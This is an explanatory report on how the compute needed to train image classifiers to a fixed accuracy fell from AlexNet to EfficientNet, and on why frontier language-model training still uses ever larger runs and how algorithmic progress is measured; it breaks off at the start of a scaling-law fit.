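# Training compute at a fixed accuracy: the image-classification record and why language-model training still needs large infrastructure

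## Two trends in training compute that seem to conflict

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model, is a common measure of what the model costs to make. Since 2012 it has moved in two directions. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to train an image classifier (a program that sorts photographs into categories) to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Meanwhile, developers have put far more compute into the best language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to estimates in *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia*, the Italian translation of a New York Times article by Bhatia (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, took nearly 10²⁷ operations to train, over fifty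 million times as many as the company's first GPT model of 2018.

Methods have improved greatly, yet a leading model still needs a data center full of specialized chips. These facts seem to conflict partly because the two figures measure different things. The 44-fold fall is in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, while the figure for GPT-6 Astra is the training compute for the best model of its day, and the best models keep getting better.

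### What training is and how to count it

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps. In the forward pass, the computer feeds an example into the network and calculates a prediction through multiplication and addition. It then computes the loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. In the backward pass, it works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then adjusts the parameters accordingly. For an image classifier, the example is a labeled photograph. For a language model, it is a stretch of text, and the prediction is the next token (a word or a piece of a word).

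Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip. Some papers use units such as the teraflop/s-day, which is the amount of computation a machine does in a day at 10¹² operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

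For a classifier the count is a product:

training compute ≈ 3 × operations per example in the forward pass × examples per epoch × number of epochs

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the loss depends on each layer's parameters and on that layer's inputs, and each of these two calculations takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass.

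AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks, makes a convenient worked example. Hernandez and Brown give it 0.77 billion operations per image, 1.28 million images per epoch and 90 epochs. Multiplied together and then by 3, that comes to about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. (Readers who check this against the paper will run into two slips. The printed formula leaves out the factor of 3, although the results include it, and the results table gives AlexNet 266.1 "teraflop/s-days" where the arithmetic yields 266.1 quadrillion operations, or about three teraflop/s-days. Neither slip affects the ratio between two networks.)

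For language models there is a shorter rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and about twice as many operations in the backward pass. A model with 10 billion parameters that trains on 200 billion tokens therefore uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The rule ignores some of the work of relating tokens to one another. In networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Papers on image networks often count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single operation, and the AlexNet figure appears to do so. Comparisons between the two fields can therefore be off by a factor of two, which is small relative to the gaps discussed here.

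Outsiders often cannot apply either rule, because the large companies no longer publish the inputs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates training compute directly when developers disclose enough, and otherwise infers it from a model's benchmark scores. An inferred figure is adequate for describing the rough size of a run but a poor basis for measuring efficiency, because the inference already relies on an assumption about how much performance a given amount of compute produces.

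The count normally covers only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leaves out both earlier experiments and later use of the model. Including the experiments can change which of two models took more compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it likely that GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. For language models, the final run consists of pre-training, which is general training on large text collections, followed by post-training, which shapes and extends the model's abilities and includes reinforcement learning (training by reward).

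Counting operations isolates improvements in training methods, while dollar cost, the more natural measure for whoever pays, mixes them with other causes. In DAWNBench, a public contest, entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a fixed accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown point out that such a fall combines better methods with cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and better use of each chip's capacity.

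### Accuracy, loss and scaling laws

To show that training now takes less compute, one has to compare models trained to the same level of performance. The image record uses ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs whose standard version has a thousand categories. Many categories, including dozens of dog breeds, are hard to tell apart, so researchers commonly report top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct category is among the classifier's top five guesses. A photograph of a husky counts as correct if the classifier's first guess is "malamute" and its third is "husky". The 44-fold result holds top-5 accuracy fixed at 79.1%, the level AlexNet reached.

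Language models have no single accuracy of this kind, and researchers often use the loss itself. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a test text. If a model always gave the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, but no model can reach that on real text because what people write next is partly unpredictable.

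Loss falls with training compute in a fairly regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity (or to the similar ones for model size and amount of data). Take an invented law in which the loss is

L = 4 × (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.05)

where C is the training compute in FLOP. At 10²⁰ FLOP the loss is 4.00. At 10²¹ it is 3.57, and at 10²² it is 3.18. Each tenfold increase in compute takes about 11% off the loss, so that halving it takes roughly a million times more compute. Real fitted laws often add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The shape explains a good deal about the size of current runs: Bhatia traces the exponential growth in computation to the finding, over the past ten years, that more compute and more data regularly produced more powerful systems.

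### Cheaper methods and larger runs

The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls as methods improve. This decline is called algorithmic progress. Many estimates for language models also count the effect of better training data, so the word "algorithmic" can be misleading.

A new method's compute multiplier is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match it. Papers also call this compute-equivalent gain or compute efficiency gain. Suppose that under the invented law above, a new method reaches a loss of 3.57 with 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, where the old method needed 10²¹. The multiplier is 4. A developer can then train the same model with a quarter of the compute, or use the full 10²¹ FLOP and reach a loss of about 3.33, which would have taken 4 × 10²¹ FLOP with the old method.

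Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier relative to some reference method or year. Hernandez and Brown used it to combine the two trends. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency of image training rose 25-fold over the same years. Multiplying the two gives an estimated 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They describe this estimate as more speculative than the rest of their work, which is fair because it applies a multiplier from one image task to systems that play games or process language. The calculation also assumes that the multiplier is the same for small and large runs. Epoch AI's newsletter introduces effective compute with the same assumption, drawing the old and new methods as parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute. It then considers a steeper line for the new method, which would make the multiplier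 grow with the size of the run.

Speeds of improvement are easier to compare as halving times. The halving time is how long the fixed-performance cost takes to fall by half:

halving time = elapsed time / log₂(reduction factor)

The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the total reduction, and the halving time is the period divided by that number. An eightfold fall over six years is three halvings, so the halving time is two years. For the image record, compute fell 44-fold over seven years. Log₂ 44 is about 5.46, and 84 months divided by 5.46 gives 15.4 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown report. The halving time of compute is also the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency. If an estimate is a yearly factor, the halving time is 12 months divided by log₂ of that factor, so a threefold gain each year corresponds to a halving time of about 7.6 months.

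The discussion so far concerns a fixed level of performance. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and the compute used to train it is a separate quantity, the frontier compute. Capability is hard to rank exactly, so researchers sometimes use size instead. In one analysis, Epoch AI counted a language model as frontier if it was among the five largest by training compute when it was released. That definition is easy to apply, but it would miss a very capable model trained with little compute.

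A hypothetical example shows how the compute needed for a fixed level of performance can fall while the compute used in the largest training runs rises. Suppose the best model in year 0 takes 1,000 units of compute to train. Each year, better methods halve the compute needed for any given level of performance, and developers quadruple the compute used in the largest run.

| Year | Compute to match the year-0 model | Compute of the largest run | Effective compute of the largest run, in year-0 terms |
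|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 64,000 | 512,000 |

After three years, the compute needed for the fixed level of performance is an eighth of what it was, and the compute used at the frontier is 64 times what it was. The two trends in the table are consistent. With the methods of year 0, the best model of year 3 would have taken 512,000 units instead of 64,000, so better methods cut the compute it needed by a factor of eight even though the frontier total rose. Matching that model will take 32,000 units in year 4 and 16,000 in year 5. OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did their work, described a similar pattern in its summary of the image result, in which a new capability typically takes a lot of compute to obtain at first and refined versions then become much more efficient.

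### Why the question stays open

The real numbers are much further apart than those in the table. Suppose a chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly right for current hardware. If a small network could keep it fully busy, the chip would finish AlexNet's training in under five minutes and that of EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 network at the other end of the 44-fold fall, in six seconds. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take the same chip more than 30,000 years, or about four months if the work were spread evenly over 100,000 such chips. OpenAI now works at roughly that scale. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes the company's president, Greg Brockman, as calling GPT-6 Astra its first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs (the kind of chip most used for training).

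The table shows that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance can fall while the compute used in frontier runs rises. It does not explain why developers would quadruple the compute in their runs when they could use less, and it is based on the assumption that better methods help equally at every scale. The AlexNet and GPT-6 Astra figures also differ in both task (images versus language) and target (a fixed level versus the frontier), so these two figures alone cannot show whether language training has come to need less compute for the same result, as image training did.

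There are four possible explanations for the contrast, and some of them are compatible. The first is that training a language model to a fixed level of ability now takes much less compute, as it does for image classifiers, and only frontier models take more. The second is that the most important improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so the efficiency gains would depend on large-scale training. The third is that much of the gain comes from better training data, including text generated by larger models, so a model that takes little compute to train may owe part of that efficiency to one that took much more. The fourth is that developers use the compute they save to train stronger models and serve more users, so efficiency and total compute rise together.

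## What GoogLeNet, ResNet and later image classifiers cost to train to the same accuracy

The main evidence that image classifiers now take less compute to train to the same accuracy comes from sixteen networks published between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown trained most of them from open-source re-implementations and recorded how many epochs each took to match or beat their own copy of AlexNet. They got the figures for EfficientNet from its designers. For the rest, they used batches of 256 images, runs of 90 epochs and the suggested settings for the example models in PyTorch, a popular neural-network library, with little further tuning. The target of 79.1% top-5 accuracy is the published result for PyTorch's AlexNet. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0%, but papers from those years did not all test their networks in the same way, so a common re-test makes the comparison fairer.

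### Training compute at AlexNet's accuracy

The table lists eleven of the sixteen networks. The last column is the compute multiplier over AlexNet, and a value below 1 means the network needs more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

| Network | Year | Epochs to match AlexNet | Operations per image (billions) | Training compute (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
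| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 368 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 2015 | 15 | 1.70 | 98 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 119 | 2.2 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 2016 | 7 | 11.46 | 308 | 0.9 |
| SqueezeNet | 2016 | 53 | 0.36 | 73 | 3.6 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
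| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6 | 44 |

The compute figures follow from the formula for classifiers in the previous section. For GoogLeNet, the formula gives 8 × 2.00 × 10⁹ × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 3, or 61.4 × 10¹⁵. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the known training runs that use the least compute, confirms that the "teraflop/s-days" label in the paper's table is a mistake. The list gives 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet, 0.71 for GoogLeNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet-b0, which agrees with the figures above.

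The 44-fold result is based only on the networks that, when they came out, needed less training compute than any earlier network to reach the same accuracy: GoogLeNet, MobileNet, the two ShuffleNets and EfficientNet. GoogLeNet held the record from September 2014 to April 2017, and no ResNet broke it.

### GoogLeNet and ResNet-50

ResNet-50 came out a year after GoogLeNet and is the better classifier, but it takes about twice as much compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Both networks reach it in eight epochs, so the difference comes entirely from the operations per image, which number 3.86 billion for ResNet-50 and 2.00 billion for GoogLeNet.

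The order changes at higher accuracies. The next table compares the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy with the compute for a full 90-epoch run, calculated from the same operation counts. It also gives the accuracy that Hernandez and Brown measured at the end of the full run.

| Network | Compute to match AlexNet (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Compute of a full 90-epoch run (10¹⁵ FLOP) | Final top-5 accuracy |
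|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 266 | 266 | 79.0% |
| VGG-11 | 368 | 2,758 | 86.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 691 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 119 | 1,334 | 92.8% |

GoogLeNet is the better choice of the two for reaching 79% accuracy, but it can't reach 92% when trained this way because it stops improving at 88%. VGG-11 is a more extreme case. It needed more compute than AlexNet at every level of accuracy that AlexNet could reach, but it could reach higher levels. A newer network may therefore need less compute than an older one at one target accuracy and more at another, so a claim that training now takes less compute is incomplete without the target.

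ResNet-50 needs extra compute at the lower target partly because of its size. Hernandez and Brown made a smaller version, with 1.4 times less depth, 1.2 times less width and 1.3 times lower image resolution. It reached AlexNet's accuracy with 2.1 times less compute than the full ResNet-50, or about 56 × 10¹⁵ operations, slightly below GoogLeNet's figure. The ResNet design was thus roughly as efficient as GoogLeNet's even at 79% accuracy, but its designers had sized the standard version for a harder target.

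### What the designs changed

Hernandez and Brown credit the 44-fold gain to sparser structure, batch normalization, residual connections, better scaling and architecture search. They ran only a few ablations, experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution. Otherwise they relied on less direct evidence, including what each network's designers credited for its gains. They note that designers have an incentive to stress what is new in their work.

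Most of the computation in these networks is convolution. A convolution slides a small filter across the image and combines the values at each position, and each layer outputs many filtered versions of the image, called channels. In a dense layer, every output channel depends on every input channel, while a sparse layer omits many of these connections and so needs fewer operations. GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, although they built the network from dense pieces because chips handle those well. ShuffleNet's designers applied sparsity more directly, in the layers that mix channels at each point of the image separately.

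Hernandez and Brown suggest crediting sparsity with at least the 4.3-fold gain that came with GoogLeNet. This is hard to accept as it stands, because GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet and takes less compute to train only because it needs 8 epochs instead of 90. GoogLeNet also differs from AlexNet in other ways, including depth, so the 4.3-fold gain is a safer measure of the whole design than of sparsity alone.

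Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network during training so that, within each batch of images, their average and spread stay similar from layer to layer. This makes training more stable and permits larger steps. In the paper that introduced it, batch normalization cut the operations needed to reach the accuracy of Inception (the family of networks that includes GoogLeNet) by a factor of 14. Multiplying 14 by GoogLeNet's 4.3 gives 60, which is more than the total gain of 44. The 14-fold saving applies to a different accuracy level, but the mismatch suggests that savings from separate techniques do not simply multiply. Hernandez and Brown tried to train a ShuffleNet without batch normalization, but it did not learn at all. They suspect it would have needed a carefully chosen starting point.

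ResNet is named for its central idea, the residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output so that the block only has to learn a correction to that input. Very deep networks were hard to train before this, because the error signal used to adjust early layers weakened as it passed back through the later ones. ResNet never held the record for least training compute at AlexNet's accuracy, but ShuffleNet and EfficientNet, which did, both use residual connections.

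Scaling means choosing a network's depth, width and image resolution together to suit the target. The smaller ResNet-50 is one example, and EfficientNet's designers reported gains of fivefold or more over cruder ways of resizing a network. They also used architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best. EfficientNet-b0 needs 1.8 times less compute than ShuffleNet v2 to reach AlexNet's accuracy. That figure excludes the compute used for the search, because the comparison covers only final training runs.

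The savings also divide into fewer operations per image and fewer epochs, and the share from each changed from one record-holder to the next. Multiplying the two savings gives the compute multiplier in the first table, apart from rounding.

| Network | Saving from fewer operations per image | Saving from fewer epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.38 | 11 |
| MobileNet v1 | 1.35 | 8.2 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
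| ShuffleNet v2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2.0 | 22 |

ShuffleNet saved compute mostly by using less of it on each image and needed more epochs than EfficientNet, which uses more compute per image but trains for only four epochs. The epoch column makes all the newer networks look somewhat better than they are. AlexNet has to train until its accuracy levels off, when each further epoch adds little, whereas the others reach that accuracy early in training, while they are still improving fast.

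### How fast the cost fell and how firm the figure is

The reported halving time of 16 months is consistent with the data from all six record-holders. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their compute figures, using the publication dates in OpenAI's list, gives 15.8 months, and the end points alone give 15.4. One table in the paper gives the period as six years, which would make the halving time about 13 months, but the publication dates span seven. Over those seven years, the original Moore's law, a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have produced an 11-fold gain.

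Hernandez and Brown also made what they call a shallow check at a higher target, ResNet-50's 92.9% top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b1, the next size up from b0, reached it in 71 epochs. They report a 10-fold reduction in training compute and a halving time of 17 months, but these numbers are harder to confirm. OpenAI lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of 23. The 0.75 is almost certainly too low. Over 71 epochs, and with the factor of 3 included, it implies that EfficientNet-b1 uses only 0.24 billion operations per image, fewer than the smaller b0. If the list omits the factor of 3, the correct figure is 2.25 and the reduction is 7.6-fold.

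The list also gives January as the date of the ResNet paper, which appeared in December 2015. EfficientNet appeared in May 2019, about 42 months later. A 10-fold fall in training compute over that period gives a halving time of 12.5 months, and a 7.6-fold fall gives 14. The check supports the claim that training compute also fell quickly for a harder accuracy target, at roughly the same rate. But it uses only two networks and uncertain inputs, so it cannot establish the halving time to within a month or two.

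The 44-fold figure depends on some choices that could reasonably have been different. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If its designers had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain and a halving time of about 17 months. Counting in whole epochs is also imprecise for a network that needs only four, since a fifth would lower the gain from 44-fold to 35-fold.

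The learning-rate schedule mattered more. The learning rate sets the size of the steps in training, and AlexNet's recipe cuts it tenfold every 30 epochs. When Hernandez and Brown gave newer networks a stepped schedule, many reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 epochs, just after the first cut. They switched those networks to a schedule that falls smoothly, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. With 31 epochs instead of 8, ResNet-50 would have needed 460 × 10¹⁵ operations, more than AlexNet. The smoother schedule is a sensible way to reach 79% accuracy with less compute, but it means that part of the gain shown in the table for newer network designs comes from how the experimenters trained the networks.

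Other considerations suggest that 44 is too low. Of these networks, only AlexNet had been tuned for this level of accuracy, and the copy used in the comparison started with better initial parameters than the original. The count also excludes savings from lower-precision arithmetic and better use of each chip. Hernandez and Brown give most weight to the possibility that the largest gain came just before the record begins. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, and matching it with the methods of 2011 might have taken far more compute. Their argument is plausible, but they did not try to measure this gain.

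The compute needed to train an image classifier to this one accuracy target seems to have fallen between 30-fold and 50-fold in seven years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown are unsure how far the trend carries over to other tasks, although they found faster falls in machine translation. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have since estimated the rate for image classifiers statistically, from a much larger set of models.

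### Training cost in dollars and minutes

The price a user pays fell much more steeply in public contests. In DAWNBench, a Stanford University group asked entrants to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, close to ResNet-50's level, and ranked them by cost and by time. Stanford DAWN's leaderboard starts in October 2017 with the organizers' own entry, a large ResNet that took more than 13 days to train on four GPUs and cost $2,323. A Google team reached the same accuracy for $12.60 by September 2018, and an Alibaba Cloud team did so for $7.43 in March 2020. (Hernandez and Brown date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, a year too early.) The cost fell 313-fold in two and a half years, partly because the starting point was expensive. The organizers' other October 2017 entry, which used different chips and software, cost $1,113.

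In a series of entries, Google trained ResNet-50 on the same rented machine, a single Cloud TPU (Google's own chip for neural networks). Between March and September 2018, the training time fell from 12 hours and 27 minutes to 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the cost fell from $82.07 to $12.60. This 6.5-fold drop in cost came from a 4.5-fold reduction in training time and a fall in the implied hourly price from about $6.60 to $4.60. Better algorithms accounted for only part of the speedup, because new versions of the software also made better use of the chip.

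Speed records are an even worse guide, because entrants can finish sooner by using more machines. The Alibaba team's $7.43 entry ran on one machine and took 21 minutes and 38 seconds. The same team used sixteen of those machines to finish in 2 minutes and 38 seconds, about eight times faster, but paid $14.42, nearly twice as much. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) found in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* that entries spread over many chips often spent more than half their time on communication between them, and that some of the fastest used as little as a tenth of their hardware's computing capacity. They also checked whether entrants had tuned their networks too closely to the contest's test images. The fast-trained networks did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, so the savings were real. Some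 of the fastest recipes were less dependable, though, and one reached the target accuracy in only three of five trials.

MLPerf, the industry benchmark that followed DAWNBench, is designed to exclude most algorithmic improvements, so it mainly tests chips, software and networking. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, MLPerf's main division requires every entrant to train the same model, which for images was ResNet-50 at 75.9% top-1 accuracy (the share of test images for which the first guess is correct). If an entry needs fewer epochs than the reference version, the organizers adjust its time to the expected number of epochs. The chip designer NVIDIA reported that training ResNet-50 took eight hours on one of its machines in spring 2017 and 80 seconds two years later on a cluster of the same kind of GPU. Most of this 360-fold reduction came from adding GPUs.

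### Since 2019

No comparable record of operation counts exists after EfficientNet. OpenAI announced that it would keep tracking the runs that used the least compute and invited submissions, but the last entry on its list is from May 2019. MLPerf last included its ResNet-50 test in version 4.1. By 2026 its headline results were for language models, and NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes entries that ran on as many as 8,192 GPUs. Evidence of later progress at a fixed ImageNet accuracy has to come from separate papers, which mostly measure training time.

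*Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* (Leavitt) reports the largest documented gain. The training-software company MosaicML left ResNet-50 almost unchanged and looked for the fastest way to train it. Its recipe reached 76.6% top-1 accuracy in 25.3 minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 180 minutes for a well-tuned standard recipe on the same machine, a 7.1-fold speed-up. The recipe processed roughly 22,000 images per second on similar machines. At that rate, 25 minutes is enough for about 26 passes through ImageNet, compared with the usual 90. By this estimate, making fewer passes accounts for a factor of about 3.5 in the speed-up.

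The remaining factor of two comes from processing each image faster, and only part of that reduces the operation count. The recipe starts with small images and enlarges them as training goes on, which saves operations because an image 160 pixels wide takes about half as many as one 224 pixels wide. It also loads images onto the chips faster, using a method from Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2023), in *FFCV*. They found that in a standard set-up the GPUs spent most of their time waiting for the main processor to decode and crop photographs, and that perfect data loading could make training up to 30 times faster. Fixing such a bottleneck saves a great deal of time but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

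Leavitt's recipe takes between 200 × 10¹⁵ and 400 × 10¹⁵ operations, depending on how small the images are, far fewer than the 1,334 × 10¹⁵ of a full 90-epoch ResNet-50 run. But EfficientNet-b1 had already reached a similar accuracy in 2019 with about 190 × 10¹⁵ operations, if we correct OpenAI's figure as above. The newer recipe is much faster than earlier ones, but it does not clearly lower the record for training compute.

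Later researchers had good reason to reduce training time instead of operation counts. *Revisiting ResNets* reports that an updated family of ResNets trains about twice as fast as the EfficientNets at similar accuracy, even though EfficientNet uses significantly fewer operations. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2023), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, show how this can happen. They split the layers of a ResNet-50 into smaller factors, which cut the operation count substantially but made the network slower. Removing batch normalization barely changed the count and made the network considerably faster. ResNet-50 spends much of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, which an operation count does not include. The sparse layers that give ShuffleNet and EfficientNet their low FLOP counts can therefore save much less time on an actual chip.

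Work from the past two years has brought smaller steps:

- *TrAct* (2024) changes how a network's first layer learns. With it, a ResNet-50 matches the accuracy of a 90-epoch run in 60 epochs, a 1.5-fold saving.
- M S, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Data Dropout*, leave out more and more of the training images as the run proceeds. They report cutting the effective number of epochs to as little as 12.4% of the usual number with no loss of accuracy. This is their best case, so it is not a typical saving on ImageNet.
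- *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) improves the way each training step is chosen. A ResNet-50 trained for 100 epochs reaches 78.05% instead of 77.42%, for about 3% more time. The gain is in accuracy at a fixed length of training, and the paper's ImageNet comparison does not convert it into compute at a fixed accuracy.
- In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents worked on an already highly tuned recipe for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. They cut the time to 96% accuracy from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds, partly by shortening the run from 45 epochs to 42.

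The contest AlgoPerf, which compares training algorithms on fixed models, comes closest to a continuing series. Its ImageNet tasks require a top-1 accuracy of about 77.4% from a ResNet-50 and 77.3% from a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network). *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) gives time limits of 63,008 and 77,520 seconds for these tasks. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) gives the same targets with limits of 49,918 and 64,292 seconds, around a fifth less. However, limits set by organizers are weak evidence of progress, and because the models are fixed, the contest cannot measure gains from better network design, which accounted for most of the improvement up to 2019.

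Methods have continued to improve since 2019, but it is unknown whether the number of operations needed to reach the same accuracy still halves every 16 months. Extending the old trend line to 2026 would be a guess.

### The rising cost of record accuracy

Reaching the best accuracy of the day took more compute over time, even as the compute needed to match AlexNet fell. In the 90-epoch runs above, ResNet-50 used five times as much compute as AlexNet and cut the top-5 error rate from 21% to about 7%.

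In Leavitt's measurements, training time rises steeply with the target accuracy when the network and the hardware stay the same. Each row gives the time MosaicML took to reach that accuracy on one machine with eight GPUs.

| Top-1 accuracy of ResNet-50 | Training time (minutes) | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 76.6% | 25.3 | 1 |
| 78.1% | 52.4 | 2.1 |
| 79.9% | 255 | 10 |
| 81.0% | 880 | 35 |

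The last 1.1 percentage points took more training time than all the earlier gains combined. One of the post's tables gives 980 minutes for 81.0%, which would make the increase in time even larger. Longer training alone was not enough. MosaicML never exceeded 79.87% in more than 500 runs without a technique that randomly distorts the training images. The technique also slowed training because it gives the main processor more work.

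To improve classifiers further, developers turned to larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Swin Transformer V2, a vision model with 3 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as ResNet-50. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) lists the training data behind several later classifiers. One is an EfficientNet-B5 trained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images, with a network trained on ImageNet as its teacher. Another learned from 400 million images, compared with 1.28 million in ImageNet's standard training set.

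Training on that much data takes a lot of compute even for an efficient network. A single pass through 300 million images with EfficientNet-b0, which takes the least compute of the networks in the first table, would take about 350 × 10¹⁵ operations. That is more than AlexNet's entire training and nearly sixty times what EfficientNet-b0 needs to match AlexNet on ImageNet alone. The much larger B5 version uses far more operations per image.

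The 44-fold figure includes none of this, because OpenAI's rules for the image record allow only ImageNet as training data. Without that rule, a network already trained on 300 million other photographs could reach 79.1% after very little ImageNet training, and counting only the ImageNet training would miss most of the compute used.

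## How algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers measure the speed of algorithmic progress in four main ways. Two of them, retraining and ablation, are experiments in which researchers train the networks themselves and control the conditions. The other two, fitting a scaling law and tracking the least training compute used to reach each performance level, rely on published results. These results cover many more models, including large ones that are too expensive to retrain, but the models differ in many ways besides the quality of their methods.

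### Retraining old and new networks

Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet study, described in the previous section, is the standard example of retraining. The method requires working code for every network and a target accuracy that the oldest one can reach. It needs no assumed formula linking compute to accuracy, but it assumes that the experimenters trained every network equally well. This is hard to ensure, as shown by the effect of the learning-rate schedule on the ImageNet figures.

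Retraining also misses the progress that first made a capability possible, as in AlexNet's case. Hernandez and Brown give the board game Go as another example. Enlarging DQN, a game-playing method from 2013, until it matched DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo might have taken a thousand times more compute, or even more, and nobody would pay for that experiment. They suggest fitting a scaling law to the old method and extrapolating it. When the extrapolation gives an astronomical number with little meaning, they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

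### Tracing the cheapest published model

Instead of training anything, a researcher can look through published models for those that reach a given level with less and less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the steps for language models. They put each model on a single scale of capability, which they calculate from many benchmarks (standard tests), and then:

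1. choose a narrow range of the scale, such as 0.8 to 1.1;
2. find the first model in that range with a known training compute;
3. keep each later model in the range that used less compute than all those before it;
4. if at least three models remain, fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against release date.

The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The method needs reliable compute figures and release dates, and it assumes that the models in a range are equally capable. It makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute.

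The results are very noisy. The compute fell 3-fold a year for the range from 0.9 to 1.2 and 400-fold a year for the range from 1.2 to 1.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues consider the method quite unreliable and use it only as a check on another estimate.

A pair of models released close together shows how badly it can fail. To convert a fall in compute into a yearly factor, one uses

yearly factor = (compute ratio)^(12 / months between releases)

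OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. The formula gives 5¹², or about 244 million-fold a year, which would mean training compute halves every 13 days. If the same two models had come out a year apart, the formula would have given fivefold a year. The two companies had developed their methods separately for years and chosen different amounts of compute, but the formula counts the whole difference as one month of progress. The same problem affects short experiments. Hernandez and Brown report that OpenAI cut the compute for its Dota 2 video-game system fivefold in two months, which works out to more than 15,000-fold a year. They warn that rates from one group over so short a period belong to a different regime from the image record.

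The choice of models matters even over longer periods. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. Among ten major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold between early 2023 and early 2025. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Only the model with the least compute counts at each date, so one unusual model, or one compute estimate that is far too low, can set the record and change the slope.

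### Fitting a scaling law that improves with time

A statistical fit uses all the models in a collection instead of only the record-holders. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a standard scaling law for language models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

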